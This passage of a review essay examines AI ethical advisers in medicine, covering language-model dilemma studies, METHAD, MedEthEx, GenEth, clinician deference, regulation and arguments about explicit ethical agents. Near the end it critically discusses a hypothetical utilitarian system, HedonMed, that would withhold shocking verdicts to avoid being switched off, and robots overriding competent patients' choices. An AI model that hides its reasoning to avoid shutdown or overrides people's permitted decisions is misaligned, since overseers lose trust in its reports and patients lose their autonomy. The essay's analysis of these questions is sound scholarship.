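The estimated weights also depend on the dilemmas researchers choose. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, where treatments can cost millions of dollars and places in trials are scarce. All 11 models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, favoured justice over the other principles. In particular, they favoured distributing resources equally over giving priority to patients with greater need. In Chandak and colleagues' more varied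 cases, justice came first for only three of 12 models.

The more natural explanation for the studies' different results is that a principle's weight depends on the type of case, as Ross would have expected, although the two studies tested mostly different models. An average over 50 assorted dilemmas may therefore poorly predict a model's advice about one patient's refusal.

### Changing one thing at a time

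Zhao and colleagues also report that the models favoured justice when a committee made the decision, but moved towards beneficence when a clinician did and towards autonomy when the patient did. The models may defer to whoever is in charge, but this is uncertain because the researchers did not vary the decision-maker within each story. Hospitals tend to convene committees for questions about scarce resources, so the models may have been responding to the scarcity instead.

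A cleaner test would change one fact and keep the rest of the description fixed. MedEthEx's cases of the frightened patient and the religious patient form such a pair. A researcher could describe the woman who refuses heart surgery to a language model, then change only her estimate of the risk from one in five to one in a hundred, and see whether the model's advice changes.

Chandak and colleagues come close to this in a test of wording. They divided each case into neutral background and one phrase for each principle involved, then rewrote one phrase at a time. Some versions kept the meaning but changed from about 20% to all of the words. Others reversed the meaning, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A preferred treatment B. They ran each version ten times on each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

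| Change to the case | Answers that differed from the model's usual choice |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Different words, same meaning | Below 9% |
| Reversed meaning | 23% |

The models were fairly robust to paraphrase. Rachel's case doesn't contradict this, because the refined question added the idea of consent to the original. Gemini 1.5 was also a much older model.

The 23% is harder to assess. Chandak and colleagues regard it as a sharp response to a change in values, but more than three quarters of the answers stayed the same. Many of the unchanged answers may be correct, because only one phrase changed and the other principles could still favour the original option. If the phrase recorded a competent patient's refusal, however, reversing it should usually change the advice. The 23% is an average across all four principles, so it doesn't show whether these models respect refusals.

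### Letting a language model read and a rule decide

Meier thinks the ideal tool would give a definite judgement in numbers and justify it in words. One way to build it would be to have a language model read the surgeon's description and assign the duty levels, then have an explicit rule such as MedEthEx's turn those levels into a verdict. The surgeon wouldn't have to enter any numbers and could see which clause of the rule produced the verdict.

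Suppose a clinician writes that his patient declines heart surgery, understands that she will probably die early without it, and is worried because one patient in five dies in the operation. The language model should identify the figure as wrong and record a decision that is less than fully autonomous. MedEthEx's rule would then recommend trying again to change the patient's mind. If the model treated the figure as correct, it would record a fully autonomous refusal, and the rule would recommend accepting it. The patient would then never learn the true risk, even though the rule worked correctly in both cases.

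Such a mistake would usually change the advice, because the verdict depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous in seven of MedEthEx's nine combinations of possible harm and benefit. By contrast, confusing some harm with severe harm never changes the verdict. The level of autonomy therefore matters most, and judging it also requires the most interpretation.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a system in which Gemma-4 31B, a language model, identifies the ethical dilemmas in a text and translates the facts and two competing duties of each into logical statements. Gemma is instructed to state duties that exclude each other where possible, such as one that requires an action and another that forbids it. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, can then confirm that the duties conflict. To settle the conflict, the system would also need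 something like MedEthEx's clauses, which include degrees of harm and benefit, because statements that are simply true or false can't express that one duty is more seriously at stake than another.

Even with such a rule, the combined design would inherit several errors:

- The description may leave out something important. If the surgeon doesn't mention that the patient's husband answered every question for her, the model cannot take it into account.
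- The description may be slanted, just as a surgeon's answers to MedEthEx's questions may be.
- The model's own balance of duties can return through the levels. One that leans towards beneficence might be quicker to classify a refusal of useful treatment as less than fully autonomous.
- The rule keeps its faults. MedEthEx's would still leave out the baby in the caesarean case, for example.

The second and third errors are worrying because a number next to the word "autonomy" would look more like an objective measurement than a chatbot's advice would, even if both came from the same unexplained predictions.

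Still, separating the reading from the rule has an advantage over asking a chatbot for a verdict, because researchers could test each on its own. They could have several ethicists assign levels to the same descriptions and check whether the model differs from them more than they differ from one another. They could also change only the patient's reason for refusing, from a lifelong belief to a false rumour, and check that the autonomy level falls while the levels for harm and benefit stay the same. Surgeons using the system could correct a wrong level and see the new verdict at once, provided they looked at the levels before deferring to the advice.

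## The risks of building ethical judgements into clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that advises health professionals or patients on decisions about care, for example by suggesting a drug dose or a diagnosis. No software that gives ethical advice appears to be in routine clinical use. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) found only five proposed tools in the literature up to September 2022. Only one, METHAD, had been built, and nobody had used it outside hypothetical cases. On the project's website, Meier and colleagues still call it a first feasibility study. Most of the evidence about the risks therefore comes from arguments, surveys of opinion and software that gives purely medical advice.

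Benzinger and colleagues collected the reasons for and against such tools from 44 publications, only one of which reported empirical research. Supporters hope that software will relieve families of some of the burden of deciding for unconscious patients, and bring ethical support to small hospitals and general practices. Opponents fear that it will reduce moral reasoning to statistics and reproduce existing biases. Benzinger and colleagues don't grade these reasons, because ethicists have no agreed standard for doing so, and the number of papers that give a reason reflects how much interest it attracted, not how strong it is. Most of the reasons concerned autonomy, and hardly any of the publications discussed how doctors would work with the software.

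Many of the 44 publications are commentaries on METHAD, and some are blunt. Barwise and Pickering called theirs *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist*, and Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called METHAD a technically sweet solution to a non-problem. In their reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), Meier and colleagues separate criticism of how they developed METHAD from the question of whether anyone should use such systems. But the two are connected, because more training cases would probably improve METHAD's advice, and doctors might then be more inclined to follow it without thinking.

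### Fixed values

Software trained on one group's judgements applies that group's values to every patient. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warned that this could bring back paternalism. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM program trained by specialists at a New York cancer hospital. It sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups, ranked by how long patients survived without disease. McDougall objected that this ranking puts a longer life ahead of everything else without presenting that as a value judgement.

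Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that would probably give her 24 months with severe side effects and one that would give her 18 months with mild ones. A program that maximises lifespan ranks the first treatment higher. But if she thinks a month with severe side effects is worth half a healthy month, and a month with mild ones is worth 0.8, the treatments are worth 12 and 14.4 healthy months to her, so the second is better for her. Another patient might choose the first because his daughter is getting married in 20 months.

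A doctor can still discuss the ranking with the patient, but an option in the amber group may get only two minutes at the end of the appointment. McDougall thinks this discussion comes too late, because the patient's values should determine the ranking. She proposes value-flexible software, which would take account of each patient's goals when ranking treatments. This could improve on current practice, since many doctors don't ask about those goals.

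*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits the debate between McDougall and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Di Nucci objected that she fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making, and that she overlooks how machine learning could make medicine more personal. He is right that a doctor can reject a ranking, but this protects patients only if doctors treat the ranking as advice. A ranking by lifespan also reflects a judgement about what matters, not just the evidence.

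METHAD is partly value-flexible, because its inputs include whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one, and how much risk she is willing to take. But the weights in its network are the same for everyone. Meier and colleagues point out that programmers can change the network's concepts and links to suit another region, culture or legal system. This would help in a country where the right to consent to some treatments doesn't depend on age, but it wouldn't help a patient whose values are unusual for where she lives.

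Making every weight adjustable would be worse. A surgeon who disagreed with a patient's refusal could lower the weight of autonomy until the program gave the recommendation he wanted. McDougall cites the designers of an urban planning simulation, who distinguished the values that their software would always support from those that mattered only to some users. An ethical adviser could similarly let the patient decide how much a longer life matters to her, but prevent anyone from changing the weight given to a competent refusal.

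The inputs can also reflect someone else's values instead of the patient's. Meier and colleagues note that people who haven't experienced a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have it. A doctor who has to estimate this for a paralysed patient who cannot speak may therefore judge life-prolonging treatment less worthwhile than the patient would. In a commentary, Sabatello criticises tools like METHAD for leaving out disability ethics. Letting patients enter the values themselves, as METHAD does, is a good solution for those who are able to.

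### Predicting what the patient would choose

When patients can't decide for themselves, a decision support system could try to predict what they would have chosen. Suppose a man arrives at hospital unconscious and has left no advance directive. A relative usually acts as his surrogate and tries to choose what he would have chosen. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* that surrogates often misjudge what the patient would have wanted, and that the task can damage their own wellbeing.

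Rid and Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from data on the treatment preferences of similar people. Lamanna and Byrne's "autonomy algorithm" would also use the patient's health records and social media. Earp and colleagues would add documents that reveal the patient's own reasons and values. Supporters argue that if these predictions are more accurate than a surrogate's, more patients will get the treatment they would have wanted.

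Average accuracy can hide the most important mistakes. Suppose that 97 out of 100 unconscious patients would accept a blood transfusion, and that the other three are Jehovah's Witnesses who would refuse. A program given only their age, sex and diagnosis will predict that everyone would accept. It will be right about 97 patients and wrong about every patient who would have refused. Adding religion to the data would correct these three predictions, but the program might then predict a refusal from a Witness who had privately decided to accept blood.

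Some critics think that correctly predicting a patient's choice doesn't respect his autonomy. Correctly predicting how a woman will vote, for example, doesn't give her a vote. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, deny that "digital twins", which imitate an individual patient, respect the patient's autonomy. This objection is weaker than it seems, because an unconscious patient can't make the choice himself and his surrogate also has to predict it. The surrogate does have one advantage, because she may know his reasons and be able to tell whether they apply to this treatment.

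Another objection is that people's preferences change unpredictably, which limits the accuracy of any model that predicts them. Surrogates' accuracy is limited for the same reason, although a wife, for example, may have noticed that her husband recently changed his mind.

A prediction is probably best used as evidence for the surrogate to consider. Suppose a program gives a 30% chance that the man would want treatment, but his wife is sure he would. If wives are three times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds in favour rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. This assumes that her opinion and the prediction don't rest on the same evidence. Following the program alone would have meant withholding treatment that he probably wanted. Some critics worry that a contrary prediction would undermine a surrogate's confidence and add to her stress, and showing her only the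 "30%" could easily do that.

Benzinger, Epping and colleagues asked 200 German anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine about an imaginary program of this kind. The doctors were hesitant about it, though they didn't reject it outright, and they viewed human ethics consultation more favourably. When they described the program's opportunities and risks in their own words, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned objectivity, while 146 feared that it would dehumanise decisions. One wrote that "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate". Because the program was imaginary, the survey measured the doctors' expectations and not the program's effects.

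None of this helps with the surgeon's dilemma. The woman who refuses heart surgery is awake, and her surgeon can ask her.

### Missing considerations

Information left out of an adviser's inputs cannot affect its advice. In one of METHAD's published examples, chemotherapy is likely to work for a ten-year-old with leukaemia, but the side effects are so bad that the parents want to stop all treatment. METHAD recommends continuing, and the ethicists agree.

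A good ethics committee would probably reach the same verdict, but it would also find out whether the parents understood how promising the prognosis was, whether doctors could relieve the side effects, and what the child wanted. It might suggest a short break before the next round of treatment. METHAD can only advise for or against the treatment, and Meier and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes many other questions people bring to clinical ethicists. One is whether to warn a patient's sister about a genetic disease when the patient has asked for secrecy.

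The inputs that Meier and colleagues describe for METHAD also leave out intentions. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares METHAD with the ADC model, which judges an agent's intentions, the deed and its consequences. A committee would respond differently to parents who wanted to stop treatment because they couldn't bear to watch their child suffer than to parents who wanted to save money, even if it recommended chemotherapy in both cases.

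One doctor in the German survey thought the main benefit of an ethics consultation was that staff and relatives pause, step back from the pressures of time and money, and ask whether what they are doing is good. A program that produced the committee's verdict in thirty seconds would lose that benefit even if it never made a mistake.

Meier and colleagues think that only larger clinical trials will show whether METHAD needs more inputs. They also accept that relying on principlism limits METHAD, since other approaches suit some problems better. Narrative ethics, for example, pays attention to the patient's life story. They would use METHAD only where principlism is an appropriate guide. This is sensible, but somebody has to recognise when principlism isn't appropriate, and a small clinic without an ethicist may have nobody who can.

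Committees overlook things too, and outsiders can at least inspect METHAD's fixed list of questions to see what is missing. The greater danger is that METHAD's output looks the same whether or not the inputs fit the case. The program could ask the doctor at the end whether anything else matters, and withhold its recommendation if the answer is yes.

### False precision

In METHAD's tests, an output of 0.55 counted as approval of the treatment because it was above the threshold of 0.5. A doctor using METHAD would see the number itself and have to decide what it meant.

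Nobody has shown that an output of 0.55 means a 55% chance that treatment is right, or that 55% of ethicists would support treatment, though it would be natural to read the number either way. Researchers could test the second reading by asking a panel of ethicists about cases with outputs near 0.55 and seeing whether about 55% of the verdicts supported treatment. METHAD's 69 cases are too few to do this across the whole scale, because spreading them evenly over ten bands would leave about seven in each.

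Even if the output were a reliable probability, 0.5 would often be the wrong threshold. Let p be the probability that treatment is right, F the harm of treating wrongly and O the harm of wrongly leaving the patient untreated. Treatment has the lower expected harm only if (1 − p)F is less than pO, or

p > F / (F + O)

The threshold for treating is 0.5 only when the two mistakes are equally bad. If forcing treatment on a patient is three times as bad as wrongly leaving her untreated, the threshold is 0.75, so 0.55 is a reason not to treat. For the child with leukaemia, wrongly stopping treatment might be four times as bad as wrongly continuing it, which would lower the threshold to 0.2.

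The ethicists may already have taken these harms into account when they set the labels. In that case 0.5 could be the right threshold for every patient, but the output would no longer measure how likely treatment is to be right. A doctor would need to know whether the output measures that likelihood or already includes the harms.

Users can tell from a score near the middle of the scale that a case is borderline, but they can't tell how uncertain the score is. METHAD could show doctors the range of outputs from several separately trained networks. If the outputs ranged from 0.35 to 0.75, a doctor would be less likely to rely on their average of 0.55. A range from 0.53 to 0.57 would at least show that the result depended little on chance in the training.

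DeMarco, Ford and Rose would prefer to avoid such numbers. In the title of their commentary, they call METHAD's method "implicit fuzzy specifications" and judge it inferior to explicit balancing. A doctor can't do much with a number like 0.55, but she can argue with the claim that a small chance of recovery doesn't justify a month of pain.

### Deference to the program

All these faults matter more if doctors follow the advice uncritically. But *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which emergency dispatchers seem to have disregarded many of a program's alerts. Researchers used recordings from Copenhagen's emergency call centre to develop the program, which listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and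 did so faster. In the trial, which used live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone.

Nobody has studied why. Hildt suggests that the dispatchers may have lacked training or trust in the program, which issued alerts without explanation and raised many false alarms. An ethical adviser that doctors ignored would do little harm, but it would waste money.

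The trial is only indirect evidence about ethical advice, because the dispatchers were judging a medical fact. A hospital can later establish whether a patient's heart had stopped, so dispatchers could learn how far to trust the alerts. A surgeon cannot test whether he was right to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, so experience is unlikely to correct him if he trusts an ethical adviser too much or too little.

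Many people expect that doctors or patients will trust these systems too much. In the German survey, 55 doctors mentioned overreliance, especially by inexperienced colleagues. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 30 people aged 65 or over, who discussed a program that would advise on the care of older surgical patients. Participants expected doctors to trust the program blindly once they got used to it, particularly when short of time. They also thought that severely ill patients might favour the program's advice over their doctor's if it offered more hope.

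The participants noticed that patients could lose a real second opinion. If two doctors each misjudge one case in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one patient in 25. If they both follow the same program, and it is wrong in one case in five, both will be wrong about one patient in five. A misjudged patient who went to another hospital that used the program would get the same mistake again and be more confident in it.

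Some participants hoped instead that doctor and program would check each other. Parchmann and colleagues reply that a doctor can catch only the errors she knows enough to recognise. This is less of a problem for an experienced surgeon who reads MedEthEx's rule than for a junior doctor who gets a number from METHAD.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses how physicians should work with AI systems when the two disagree. In ethics, a disagreement could be a program's most useful output. If MedEthEx recommends trying again to change a patient's mind and the surgeon disagrees, he can trace the advice to an answer he gave about the patient's understanding, and then check that answer with her.

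An experiment could measure how much doctors defer to a program's advice. Doctors would judge written cases in which patients refuse treatment, receive advice that the researchers had randomly made good or bad, and then judge the cases again. The number who abandoned a correct decision to respect a competent patient's refusal would show how dangerous bad advice is. Giving some doctors only a number and others a readable rule would show whether explanations help. This is still uncertain because, as Hildt points out, there are few data on the effects of explainability. Meanwhile, a hospital could require doctors to record their own judgement before they see the program's.

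### Loss of skill and unclear responsibility

Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *Ethical Algorithmic Advice*, argue that relying on an algorithm will probably limit the ethical sensitivity that people gain from working through difficult cases. Suppose a junior doctor sees 40 refusals of treatment in a year and lets a program handle the 35 that seem routine. She saves time but gets little practice at noticing when a refusal isn't routine, which the program depends on her to do.

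Meier and colleagues also suggest using METHAD to train medical students and future ethicists. A student could write down her verdict, compare it with METHAD's, and change one input at a time to see which facts alter the advice. Whether a program builds or erodes skill probably depends on whether people use it before or after thinking about the case. Researchers could test this by giving trainees new cases to judge without the program six months after training.

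One participant in Parchmann and colleagues' study feared that hospital managers would use the technology to replace good doctors with cheaper, less qualified staff, who would be less able to recognise the program's mistakes.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a hospital had used METHAD before its makers corrected how it handled refusals by competent patients, and a doctor had followed its advice and given a Jehovah's Witness a transfusion against his will. The doctor could blame the program and the hospital that bought it. The hospital could blame the developers, who had trained it on too few refusals. The developers could reply that they had only offered advice and the doctor had made the decision. One doctor in the German survey feared that staff would assume the program was responsible and stop thinking for themselves.

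Meier and colleagues say that people must be able to override or appeal an algorithm's decisions, and that they do not intend METHAD to be used unsupervised in the foreseeable future. This rightly leaves a human in charge, but it could also make a doctor responsible for advice she had no time to check. A cautious doctor might also worry more about having to explain why she ignored the program than why she followed it. Requiring doctors to justify the decision in their own words, without citing the program's output, would reduce the pressure to follow it.

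Meier and colleagues imagine that algorithms might one day be used in overwhelming emergencies, when staff face more moral decisions than they can make. They see the most to gain there, but supervision would also be hardest, because nobody could check each recommendation. METHAD would also be the wrong tool, because such emergencies usually involve a shortage of beds, equipment or staff, and METHAD leaves out justice.

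### How the law would treat an ethical adviser

Neither American medical device law nor the European Union's AI Act mentions software for ethical advice, so its legal position has to be inferred from more general rules. The US Congress exempted some decision support from medical device regulation in 2016. The AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The inferences in the right-hand column are not rulings by any regulator or court.

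| What the law says | What it probably means for an ethical adviser |
|---|---|
| US: software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease | METHAD could qualify, because it recommends for or against treatment. MedEthEx is less clear, because it only advises whether to talk to the patient again |
| US: the exemption covers recommendations to health professionals | A version of METHAD for patients and relatives, which its makers suggest, could not use the exemption |
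| US: the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently | A surgeon can check MedEthEx's four clauses. METHAD's 54 weights are readable but hard to follow, and a chatbot's stated reasons may not be its real ones |
| EU: AI is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | METHAD would probably be high-risk if its purpose counts as medical, because software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment |
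| EU: AI for triaging emergency patients is high-risk | An adviser for overwhelmed emergency departments would probably be covered |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The new guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This may not help software that gives ethical advice, because people consult it when they can see a case for more than one option. A program that recommended only one of those options might not qualify.

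The AI Act's high-risk duties include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping records and allowing effective human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties address several of the dangers of an ethical adviser, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original Act placed medical devices in this group.

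The Act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and their makers to declare how accurate they are. METHAD's makers could declare that it agreed with their labels in 75% of test cases, but a regulator would have to decide whether those labels were the right standard, and device regulators have little experience of assessing ethicists' judgements.

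## The case for explicit ethical agents and the case against

A hospital can avoid the risks of an ethical adviser by not using one, but risks are harder to avoid with machines that act on their own. A care robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine has to decide what to do when she refuses, and doing nothing could harm her. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson conclude that such machines should be explicit ethical agents, which represent ethical principles and reason from them. Some critics reply that safe machines would be enough. Others think the Andersons chose the wrong ethical theory, or doubt that morality consists of principles.

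### The Andersons' argument

The paper in which Anderson and Anderson presented GenEth contains most of the argument:

1. Autonomous machines will probably raise ethical issues that their designers cannot foresee.
2. A complete list of which action is preferable in every situation would therefore be difficult or impossible to write.
3. Which action is preferable depends on a fairly small set of ethically relevant features, so a short principle can replace the list and cover new cases.
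4. A machine with a stated principle can justify a choice by citing the clause that decided it and the cases behind that clause.
5. Ethicists agree about many particular cases, and people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.
6. Where ethicists genuinely disagree, machines should not make the decision.

Designers can fail to foresee a situation because it combines familiar features in a new way or because it has a feature they never thought of. A principle helps with new combinations. The Andersons' eldercare robot has seven duties, and if each duty differential can run from −4 to +4, two actions can differ in about 4.8 million ways. A principle with ten clauses is much easier to write than a list of that length. But it would be feasible to list an action for every combination of this robot's ten perceptions. There are only 1,024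 combinations, so an ethicist who spent a minute on each would finish in about 17 hours. With twenty perceptions, the list would need more than a million entries.

Neither a list nor a principle helps with a feature that nobody thought of, as the silent patient case in GenEth showed. If a resident starts choking and the robot cannot perceive it, the robot will keep looking for tasks.

The claim about justification is partly right. If a patient's daughter asks why the robot reported her mother, it can cite the clause about harm and a similar case in which ethicists thought that reporting was right. But it can't give the ethicists' reasons, because a GenEth case contains only features and a verdict. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an intuition is not an argument. They also claim that professional ethicists' intuitions are no better than other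 people's, but their evidence is weak. As they admit in a footnote, the review they cite is about whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs.

People plausibly agree more about how machines should act than about how other people should. A nurse at the end of a double shift has a claim to rest, which may conflict with a patient's wish for company, whereas a robot has no such claim. But a patient's wishes can conflict with her health whoever looks after her. The Ethical Turing Test found more agreement about medication reminders than about refusals of treatment, but this result doesn't separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of the subject matter. A better test would give ethicists the same dilemmas with either a nurse or a robot as the caregiver.

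Leaving disputed decisions to people has a practical problem. As Hooker and Kim put it, "not making a choice is itself a choice". If ethicists are evenly split over whether to report a refusal, a robot that declines to decide will not report it, which half of them think is wrong. The Andersons' later version of the policy, which is better, would not let machines act autonomously in any domain where ethicists lack a consensus about the decisions a machine might face. But ethicists might agree about nearly all medication reminders and disagree about a few, and the robot would still need a default for those, such as calling a nurse.

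### Whether safe design is enough

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) argues that robots don't need to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can comfort residents or hurt them, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to think about right and wrong. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, contributes to decisions about life and death, but the human operator makes them. The growing number of robots in hospitals therefore doesn't make moral machines inevitable.

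Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Even an unpredictable machine can be harmless in the right setting. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may not know its next move, but it can only play Go. If a "moral" robot is one that doesn't hurt people, they would call it a safe robot, because calling it "moral" encourages patients to believe that it cares about them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and say that developers must give better reasons for building them.

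*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers and commentators, including the Andersons. The contributors wrote separately and often disagree. Fabio Fossa points out that Corti has no moral role only because it isn't autonomous. If a city automated its whole emergency service, the program would have to decide who gets an ambulance.

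Fossa also imagines a robot that feeds a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating, and the robot goes on feeding her. It is safe, because it doesn't hurt her, but it is force-feeding a competent adult. This is a good objection to the claim that safety is enough, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics is more than safety. But it doesn't show that the robot must reason from a principle, because its designers could program it to stop whenever a competent patient refuses food.

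Alejandro Rosas similarly argues in his reply that, in a limited domain, designers can turn ethical principles into rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", which the machine can follow without representing the principles. He thinks this is enough for today's healthcare robots. He expects machines to need moral reasoning only once they can learn about any subject and move freely through the world. On current robots, he is closer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins than to the Andersons.

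Adam Poulsen favors both built-in safety features and explicit ethical reasoning, with safety first. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anyone. It could also let an impatient user steer and set the speed, because she values her independence, but would take back control if she was about to crash. The sensors don't need ethical reasoning, but deciding how much freedom to give a particular user might.

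Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, is more sceptical. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. A robot that sorts its actions by a learned principle has a similar weakness, because reversing the order would make it choose the worst action. Winfield also thought the moratorium was premature because explicit ethical agents existed only as laboratory prototypes.

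### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot brings it, it could be contributing to a poor choice about health or doing its job well. They use the example to argue against the idea that moral robots could prevent their own misuse, because someone would first have to say what a good robot would do, and here that isn't clear.

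The replies in Poulsen and colleagues give three answers:

- Poulsen would design the robot to put wellbeing before pleasure, which suggests that it should refuse.
- Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's purpose. If it only fetches things, it resembles an extendable grabber and should bring the wine. If the user has accepted it as a carer for her health, it should probably refuse. But patients can also refuse care, and in palliative care her comfort may matter more than her health, so Neely thinks a care robot might benefit from being able to weigh such considerations.
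- The Andersons see a conflict between respect for autonomy and the duty to prevent harm, which a learned principle should settle. If the patient's doctor has asked the robot to contact her when he drinks more than a certain amount, because this could be a sign of depression or interfere with his medicines, it should contact her and not bring the wine.

In the Andersons' answer, the doctor's instruction sets a fixed limit, and the case goes to a human when the patient exceeds it. The robot therefore hardly needs a learned principle.

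Under MedEthEx's rule, the answer depends on whether the request is fully autonomous. Suppose the robot can either bring the wine or question the request, and that the wine would do some harm and give some pleasure. Bringing it then has differentials of −2 on nonmaleficence and +2 on beneficence. On autonomy, the differential is +3 if the request is fully autonomous and +2 if it isn't. Under the rule, the robot should bring the wine in the first case and question the request in the second. But it would be very hard for a robot to judge whether somebody who has had three glasses is still making a fully autonomous decision.

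A robot following GenEth's medication principle would question the request in both cases, because under that principle any difference in harm is decisive. It would also question a request for a second slice of cake if it scored the cake as slightly harmful. Such questioning is reasonable when a patient misses an important pill, but intolerable from a robot that serves meals.

The three replies differ partly because each adds different facts to the story. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that people will easily agree on how machines should treat them.

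### The utilitarian objection

The Andersons prefer Ross's duties to utilitarianism partly because Ross allows for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this begs the question, because an exception is needed only if the intuition behind it is correct, which utilitarians dispute. For example, the Andersons would count it in a theory's favour that it lets a religious patient refuse a life-saving antibiotic, while a utilitarian who thinks the patient should take the antibiotic would count it against the theory.

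Lucas and Comstock defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, a variant of the theory behind the Andersons' early program Jeremy, which holds that an agent should choose an action that produces enough happiness, even if another would produce more. A draft of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes an imaginary machine, HedonMed, that would work this way. When it lacked time or information, it would follow rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties. Once it had both, it would calculate the effects on everyone's happiness and follow the result instead of the rules. It would count a patient's autonomy only as part of her welfare, and on rare occasions would override even a fully autonomous decision.

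Lucas and Comstock say that their theory gives the same verdict as prima facie duties in the case of the eldercare robot. But the two could easily differ on the religious patient. Under MedEthEx's rule, the machine would accept his refusal. Suppose that another conversation has a 1% chance of changing his mind, and that he would then live for another 20 years. The expected gain is 0.2 years, or 73 days. Unless the conversation would reduce his happiness by as much as 73 days of life would add, a machine that considered only his happiness would try again, and would do so the next morning too if the chance was still 1%.

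A utilitarian can reply that constant pressure would make patients trust hospitals less, or that a man who gave in might feel guilty for the rest of his life. These are good points, but the verdict would then depend on the size of effects that nobody has measured.

Using "needed exceptions" to argue for Ross does beg the question. This is less of a problem for learned principles, because they depend on agreed verdicts and don't require Ross's theory to be true. According to the draft, HedonMed would also have to start from experts' judgements, as there is no obvious alternative. But HedonMed could later reveal that the experts were wrong, whereas a learned principle follows their verdicts until ethicists revise them.

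The draft gives up much of this advantage. It says HedonMed would have a decisive reason not to return a decision so shocking that everyone would agree to switch the system off. Doctors then could not tell whether its advice came from its calculation or was a more acceptable substitute. HedonMed would also depend again on the intuitions it was supposed to correct.

The draft also misdescribes the Andersons' method by adding up duty levels. Late in its example, reminding a patient about her medicine scores +2, +2 and −1, a total of 3. If waiting scores −2, −2 and +2 by then, its total is −2, so the robot should remind her. But the learned rule that the draft quotes doesn't add up levels, and a robot following it would accept the patient's refusal because her refusal is fully autonomous.

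Hooker and Kim make the same mistake in their example of a company that falsely accuses a manager of fraud to please 10,000 shareholders. They argue that the Andersons would need to score the violation of her autonomy as −10,001 to prevent this. MedEthEx's clause for full autonomy would protect her however many people stood to gain, if not framing her scored at least 3 points higher on autonomy than framing her. GenEth's medication principle would not protect her, because its large-benefit clause sets no minimum for autonomy. So the example shows the danger of applying a principle outside the domain in which a program learned it.

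### The particularist objection

Particularists doubt that any set of principles can determine what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as a generalist about prima facie duties but a particularist about overall duty, because he thought no general rule could settle conflicts. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy also doubts the principles of prima facie duty. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the opposite side.

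Suppose a guest at a birthday dinner and a recovering alcoholic both ask a robot for wine, and both would enjoy it enormously. The guest's enjoyment is a reason to bring the wine, but the alcoholic's may be a reason not to, because the more he enjoys one glass, the harder it will be to refuse the next.

The clauses of a learned principle can let the importance of a duty vary with the circumstances. In MedEthEx, for example, a large benefit matters only when a patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous. However, a duty can't count for an action in one case and against it in another. Each clause only sets minimums for the differences between two actions' levels on each duty, so raising an action's level on any duty can never make that action less preferable. If enjoyment counts as a benefit, more enjoyment can never count against the action that produces it.

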